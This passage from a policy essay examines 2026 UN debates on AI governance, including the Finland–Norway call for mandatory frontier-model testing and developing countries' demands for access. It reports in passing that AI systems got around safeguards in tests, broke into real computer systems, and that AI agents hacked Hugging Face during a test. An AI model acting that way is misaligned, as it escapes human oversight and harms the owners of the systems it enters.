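The follow-up put more emphasis on access to AI than on safety. On 17 July, the day after China's new AI organisation signed up its first members in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out three priorities at a conference there: capacity in developing countries, international safety standards and environmental sustainability. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to build AI skills, and that Guterres would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. On safety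 standards, he only appealed to governments to adopt common approaches to testing.

### New York: 128 delegations and 22 leaders

By September, 128 delegations had raised AI at the United Nations, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his count. About two-thirds of UN members therefore mentioned AI, but we can't tell from the count how many were worried about catastrophe, since a request for cheaper computing power would also be included.

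On 21 September, Finland and Norway published their call for mandatory testing, which also said that AI must stay under human control. Campaigners and newspapers reported that 21 or 22 countries backed it. The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatures at its launch, but these represent 20 countries, because two are from Finland and one is from the president of the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, still without the United States or China, and the total later passed 30.

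Eleven of the first 20 countries are in Europe, and two more are Canada and Australia. The other seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The original list included no Latin American countries and left out Morocco, despite its unusual caution about advanced AI.

The leaders cited AI systems that had got around safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. They asked governments for testing, incident reports, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. They also wanted UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

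Of all the texts from the wider forums, this one deals most directly with catastrophic risk. It also includes the demand for access, since the leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". But it contains nothing specific about discrimination, job losses, surveillance or the treatment of data labellers. It also binds nobody, because the signatories set no deadline and did not promise to keep untested models out of their own markets.

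The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, briefed the Security Council that week. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face over the summer during an OpenAI test. At a Council session on AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating.

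The American president, Donald Trump, had already opposed international control of AI in a speech the day after the declaration, saying his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to have its own computing power and models and be able to audit them.

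Estimates of what AI could do for poor economies help explain why so many delegations wanted access, but they differ widely. Dunya News reports the World Bank's view that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in ten years if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the same period, or about 0.4% a year. If the IMF is right, the region would lose little by waiting a year for a safer system, but if the World Bank is right, the same delay could mean losing about a decade of development, and a government could reasonably resist it.

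### Did wider participation dilute attention to catastrophe?

Safety had a smaller share of the agenda in New Delhi and Geneva than at Bletchley, as supporters of small groups would predict. But the change began in 2025, when France, a rich country with its own AI companies, dropped "Safety" from the summit's name. Hosts choose their agendas, and by then many governments had become more interested in investment.

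A smaller share also doesn't mean less work gets done. Bletchley led to safety institutes and an international scientific report, and no later summit has matched that. But the UN panel warned every government about loss of control, including many that no safety institute had ever contacted.

In September, the US government rejected international control outright, while Kenya and South Africa asked for mandatory testing, so poorer countries were not the main obstacle to stronger rules. A narrower meeting at the White House the following week produced only a voluntary commitment, signed by six American companies. Leaving out the Global South evidently doesn't guarantee strict safety rules.

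There is little evidence that the wider forums caused the new interest in catastrophic risk. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wrote that "dozens of leaders" had called for urgent action on catastrophic risks that week. He was campaigning for such action as head of the Future of Life Institute, and he did not attribute any of the change to wider participation. The summer's break-ins and researchers' public warnings are a simpler explanation. Two European governments led the declaration, and most African and Latin American governments had not signed it when it appeared.

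The Kenyan and South African signatures, however, contrast with the earlier documents that Iluobe and Selvan studied, in which both governments said little about structural risk. Within months of the study, their presidents supported an institution that would respond to dangerous levels of capability. Signing a short text is much easier than rewriting a national strategy, so it is too early to conclude that their priorities have changed.

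### Did talk of catastrophe silence other demands?

The demand for access appeared on every agenda, in the panel's findings, in Wagner's speech and even in the declaration about human control. Fear of catastrophe may have helped this demand, because a government that wants inspections in other countries has a reason to pay for inspectors there.

Demands for protection from present harms made less progress in New York. An African government can ask for computing power alongside safety tests, and a rich country can agree without changing anything at home. Demands for better pay for data labellers or limits on police surveillance are more awkward, sometimes for the government that would have to make them. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear their authorities' use of facial recognition. Such governments had reasons to keep surveillance out of an international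 text long before anyone at the United Nations discussed superintelligence.

The New York declaration therefore only partly fits the distraction objection. It is about frontier models and omits the harms that civil society groups care about most. But those groups had not got what they asked for in New Delhi or Geneva either, where catastrophe took up much less of the agenda. Corporate power and governments' own interests are obstacles to their demands in both kinds of forum.

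None of these meetings divided up a budget or passed a binding rule, so participants never had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risk. The proposed Global Fund for AI could require that choice. If governments pay into it, its managers will have to divide the money among computing power, protecting people from fraud and discrimination, and laboratories that can test frontier models. Countries with a vote on that budget would have more influence than they had in any of the four forums.
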